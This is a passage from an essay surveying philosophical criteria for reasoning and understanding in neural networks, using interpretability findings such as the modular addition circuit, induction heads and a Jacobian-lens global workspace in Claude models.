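Critics of Block's argument object that Blockhead could never exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that an imaginary counterexample is enough to make a point about what intelligence is. But the objection does matter for real systems. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. A more careful sceptic will say that the models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and do badly when a problem is unlike any of them.

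The criterion is also easy to meet. A pocket calculator computes sums instead of looking them up, but few people think it reasons. Doing more than looking up answers is probably necessary for reasoning, but it can't be sufficient.

### One principle behind many cases

Beckmann and Queloz set a higher standard, although they write about understanding rather than reasoning. They describe understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three tiers of it by what a network connects.

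| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing or property | A pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet for transport infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes |
| State of the world | Separate things, through facts that could have been otherwise | The Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco; the discs on Othello-GPT's board |
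| Principled | Many facts, through one rule that covers them all | The modular addition circuit |

The middle tier covers both fixed facts and changing situations. In the simplest picture, a network stores the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco as a strong weight between two neurons, one that is active when the text concerns the bridge and one that represents being in San Francisco. Real networks spread each concept across many neurons. Such connections stay fixed after training, but the board in an Othello game changes, so Othello-GPT has to work it out again after every move.

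The highest tier requires a principle that connects facts, so a general procedure is not always enough. Many language models contain an *induction head*, a circuit that completes repeated sequences. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, one part of the circuit marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the mark and copies "Jordan". This works even for random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

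They argue that principles are valuable because someone who has one can deal with new cases without relying on remembered ones. Their main example is the modular addition circuit, which replaces thousands of separate sums with a few true principles of trigonometry. They think the circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, and they even count weight decay as a pursuit of simplicity. That last point is weak, because the engineers imposed weight decay on the network.

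The calculator is a problem for this criterion too, since it also applies one method to every sum. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its method from examples, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But if someone copied the finished weights into a second, untrained network, that network would do the same calculation without having discovered anything. If discovery is what matters, the answer depends on the training process, and examining the finished circuit can't settle it. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish understanding from abstract reasoning that applies in any domain, so a circuit could reach their highest tier without reasoning in that sense.

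### Intermediate results that drive the answer

Researchers who study two-step questions often look for an intermediate result. He and colleagues, for example, credit a network with compositional reasoning only if it recovers the unstated link, such as Michelle, on the way to the answer. The argument for this criterion is that reasoning proceeds from one thing to another. If a conclusion depends on a step, changing the step should change the conclusion predictably.

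In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a new method called the Jacobian lens and found strong evidence of such steps in Anthropic's models. For each token, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the chance that the model will produce that token, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction in the activations for each token. When the activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is primed to produce "spider", though it may never do so.

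The researchers gave the models the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens detected "spider", which appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

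The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers, which suggests the model used the intermediate before working out the answer. The lens also found the steps of longer calculations in order, such as 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

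The modular addition circuit meets this criterion only weakly. The network needs the coordinates of the sum on each circle and does worse than guessing without them. But those coordinates are just the answer in another form, so replacing the coordinates for 13 with those for 20 would presumably make the network answer 20. The circuit has no separate intermediate fact like the spider, which leads to the number of legs.

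The swap test requires an intermediate state to represent something in particular, and changing that state has to produce the answer that would follow from the change. Without this test, the criterion would exclude almost nothing, because any network with several layers has intermediate states.

A model's written steps need the same test. When people write out a proof, each line usually depends on the ones before it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model's chain of thought can be invalid even when its answer is correct, and that training on meaningless steps can sometimes improve a model's answers. A sensible chain of thought is therefore not enough to show that the model used those steps.

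### Independence from subject matter

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way for any content. A model that has learned to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" uses an association between those words. Someone who reasons from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q" can put any statements in place of P and Q. The argument for requiring reasoning to be independent of content is that this independence explains how people can reason about things they have never encountered.

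The modular addition circuit treats every pair of numbers alike, so it does more than associate particular inputs with particular answers. But it works on only 113 symbols, and its method suits only cyclic quantities. The induction head does better on this criterion, although Beckmann and Queloz rank it lower, which illustrates why the criteria should be kept separate.

Millière and Buckner describe stricter and looser criteria for reasoning. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require reasoning to apply a logical rule to representations with sentence-like parts. The circuit doesn't meet this criterion, because its representations are points on a circle, which have no such parts. Buckner has argued that animals can reason with maps or other non-verbal representations, using good heuristics instead of logic. The circuit could plausibly count as reasoning on that view, because it applies a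 general method to the structure of its inputs.

Small transformers can learn more general methods than this. Wu and colleagues trained one to follow variables through short programs. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the network has to work out that c is 5. It first relied on shallow heuristics tied to particular content, and later learned a procedure that worked for any variable names and values.

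Logical arguments are a harder test in language models, because the models also store a lot of knowledge about the statements in the arguments. In 2025, Geonhee Kim and colleagues looked for the circuit that models use to complete syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". They found a circuit that helps produce the conclusion by suppressing B, the term that the premises share. It works for different subjects, but other parts of the model that carry everyday knowledge interfere with it.

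Beckmann and Queloz give an example with two arguments, both of which they describe as valid. In the first, all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. In the second, all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. A model is less likely to accept the second because its premises are absurd. Marco Valentino and colleagues, also in 2025, reduced this kind of bias by adjusting the model's activations, so the bias is at least partly separable from the logic.

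People have the same bias. In the argument "All oaks are trees, and some trees lose their leaves in autumn, so some oaks lose their leaves in autumn," the conclusion is true but does not follow, because the trees that lose their leaves might not include any oaks. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. The table shows how often they accepted the argument.

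| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Requiring reasoning to be completely independent of subject matter would therefore rule out much human reasoning. Millière and Buckner also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that language models share this bias on several kinds of logical problem. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer.

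A defender of the criterion can reply that people can at least notice the bias and correct for it. Beckmann and Queloz similarly say that people can override their heuristics. The participants in the 1983 study often failed to correct for the bias, even though their task was to judge the logic. A more reasonable version of the criterion would require a method that works for any subject but allow other influences to interfere with it. Kim and colleagues' models nearly meet that version, at least for the syllogisms they complete well.

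### Finding new rules at the time of use

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, looks for the ability to find a rule that the solver hasn't learned before. Skill at a fixed task shows little about intelligence, because a designer may have built it in or the solver may have learned it from an enormous number of examples. A solver that finds a new rule from three examples can't have relied on either.

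The modular addition circuit fails this criterion because it can't learn a new rule from examples in its input. Treating the training process as part of the system would not help much, since the network trained on about 38 million sums, counting repeats, before it generalised.

Beckmann and Queloz object that failing this test doesn't rule out every kind of understanding. They borrow psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the ability to apply what one has learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem. The circuit has crystallised understanding of one principle and no fluid understanding. An accountant who applies a familiar method to new figures also relies on a rule she already has, and it would be odd to deny that she is reasoning.

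Chollet's position allows for this, since a 2024 post of his described a continuous spectrum between reusing learned program templates and actual reasoning. The circuit would be near one end. Language models are harder to place on the spectrum. Recent ones have very high ARC scores and clearly solve many puzzles they have not seen, but some earlier models reached right answers through unintended rules.

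### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In his 2014 paper *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian set the most demanding criterion. According to his Taking Condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws the conclusion for that reason. He argues that without this condition, we could not distinguish reasoning from one thought causing another. He imagines a depressive who thinks about the suffering in the world whenever he notices that he is having fun. Noticing the fun causes the thought about suffering, but he doesn't infer that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

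Nothing in the modular addition network represents the two inputs as reasons for the answer, so the circuit fails this criterion. Millière and Buckner point out that language models will also fail it if they have no beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. A model may write "therefore" only because it has learned where people use the word, without representing one claim as a reason for another.

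Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think this criterion makes reasoning too intellectual, because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do. Boghossian replies that he is describing reasoning that a person does deliberately, not processes that merely take place in the person's brain. This makes the criterion more defensible, but it also makes the circuit's failure to meet it less interesting, because he never meant it to cover systems like this one.

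The condition may also lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, a person would seem to need another inference to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian tries to avoid this by treating inference as following a rule, which doesn't add a premise. He accepts that he may have to treat rule-following as basic and leave it unexplained. Without an explanation of what rule-following is, researchers will find it difficult to know what to look for in a network.

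### Many mechanisms and a shared workspace

Language models complicate every criterion because they use a great many methods, rather than one main method like the modular addition network. Beckmann and Queloz call such a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. For example, Claude uses at least two paths to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

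These mechanisms also vary in quality. Merullo and colleagues distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that nothing central coordinates a model's circuits and heuristics. They compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone, so a circuit that has the right principle can be outvoted by heuristics, as happens with syllogisms. A person can notice that a heuristic is misleading and look for a simpler principle that explains more. Since models seem to lack this control, Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success gives us less reason to trust a model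 than to trust a person.

The Jacobian lens provides evidence against part of this picture. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions it finds form a shared workspace that many parts of the model read from and write to. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace they share. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing while she deliberately plans a shopping trip.

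In one test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's workspace. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model needed the workspace to report or reason about the language, but not to write in it.

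Information can also enter the workspace when a task requires it. Models track the length of a line so that they can break it in the right place, but the lens showed no trace of this count while the model was just continuing a text. The count appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was, and it appeared more often when they asked for the first letter of the number, which required a further step.

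The workspace makes up a small part of the activations but has a large effect on reasoning. In 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the representation of the unstated link into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside gave the predicted answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change from spreading into the workspace.

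To test whether different processes read the same representation, the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" and asked several questions. The model gave the capital, language and continent of China. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked especially badly, perhaps because the model does simple arithmetic outside the workspace or because the lens does not capture how it represents small numbers. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

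These findings count against the idea that a model's mechanisms work almost entirely in isolation, but they don't show that the model has central control. Mechanisms can share information without anything resolving conflicts between them. Nobody has shown that the workspace gives priority to the logical circuit over everyday knowledge when the two conflict in a syllogism. The Spanish passages also support Beckmann and Queloz in one respect, because the model kept writing in one language while reporting another.

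Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including two who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, regard the finding as a landmark but describe several differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely once it is strong enough, and loops of activity keep it there. The model has no such loops while it computes a token. However, later analyses found that its workspace settles quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence.

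Another difference is that the model's workspace can hold about 25 active tokens, while people can usually keep only three or four things in mind. But many of those tokens concern the same idea, and later analyses put the number of separate ideas at around six. The model did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it also had to hold a concept in mind, which also suggests limited capacity. The original experiments used Anthropic's models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

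### What a world model leaves out

A network could have an accurate world model, and even a workspace for using it, without understanding what it represents. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue this in *Beyond World Models* with three examples from philosophy. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change. They claim only that having such a model is not enough for understanding, not that AI can't understand the world.

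The first example is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel repeatedly around a network of chains. To find out whether 641 is prime, a person sets up 641 dominoes in the input chain and pushes the first. The machine tests for divisors, and if it finds one, a particular chain falls.

With 641 as the input, that chain never falls. Someone with a perfect model of the dominoes could explain that each one stayed up because its neighbour did, and trace this back to the first push. But the better explanation is that 641 is prime, and primality is not a property of any domino. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking the dominoes, however accurately, would not provide that explanation.

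The second example is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that checking each step of a proof is different from understanding why the steps come in that order. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes supposes that a complete list of them exists, multiplies the primes on it and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result has a prime factor missing from the list. If the list were 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result would be 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A program could treat each line of the proof as a state and confirm that the next one follows, without understanding why someone would think to add 1.

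Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990 shows this more clearly. It proves that any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For a prime p, it considers all the triples of positive whole numbers with

x² + 4yz = p.

For p = 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs up all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up triples, and since their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

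Anyone can check Zagier's rule with some algebra, but it is hard to see how someone would come up with it. Gupta and Pruthi draw on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who lists abilities that go with understanding a proof, such as identifying the key step, explaining why someone would try it, and summarising the strategy. Modelling the proof as a sequence of states provides none of these abilities.

Their third example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. A person could picture this perfectly and still find it arbitrary. Bohr proposed it to explain why heated elements give off light at a few precise frequencies. A jump between two fixed orbits releases a fixed amount of energy, which corresponds to one frequency. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a person doesn't understand the theory as a solution unless they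 know what problem it was meant to solve.

One could object that a world model could include these things, with a state for "641 is prime" or for the light that Bohr wanted to explain. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if researchers can add any state they like, they can make the framework fit anything, and the claim that world models explain understanding cannot be disproved. The understanding would come from the states the researchers had added.

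This reply goes too far when applied to claims about particular networks. Researchers can decide in advance to look for primality, train a simple probe to find it, and check whether changing the network's representation of it changes the output. Either test could fail. The reply works better against the general claim that understanding consists in having a world model, because that claim doesn't specify which states a model needs.

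The examples of proofs and of Bohr's atom are also harder to answer than the dominoes, because they concern the reasons for choosing a method or theory. The modular addition network has a similar gap. Someone who understands its method can explain that circles suit the task because counting past 112 returns to 0, just as a full turn returns to the starting point. The network uses this fact in every sum, but researchers have found nothing in it that represents the fact as a reason for using circles.
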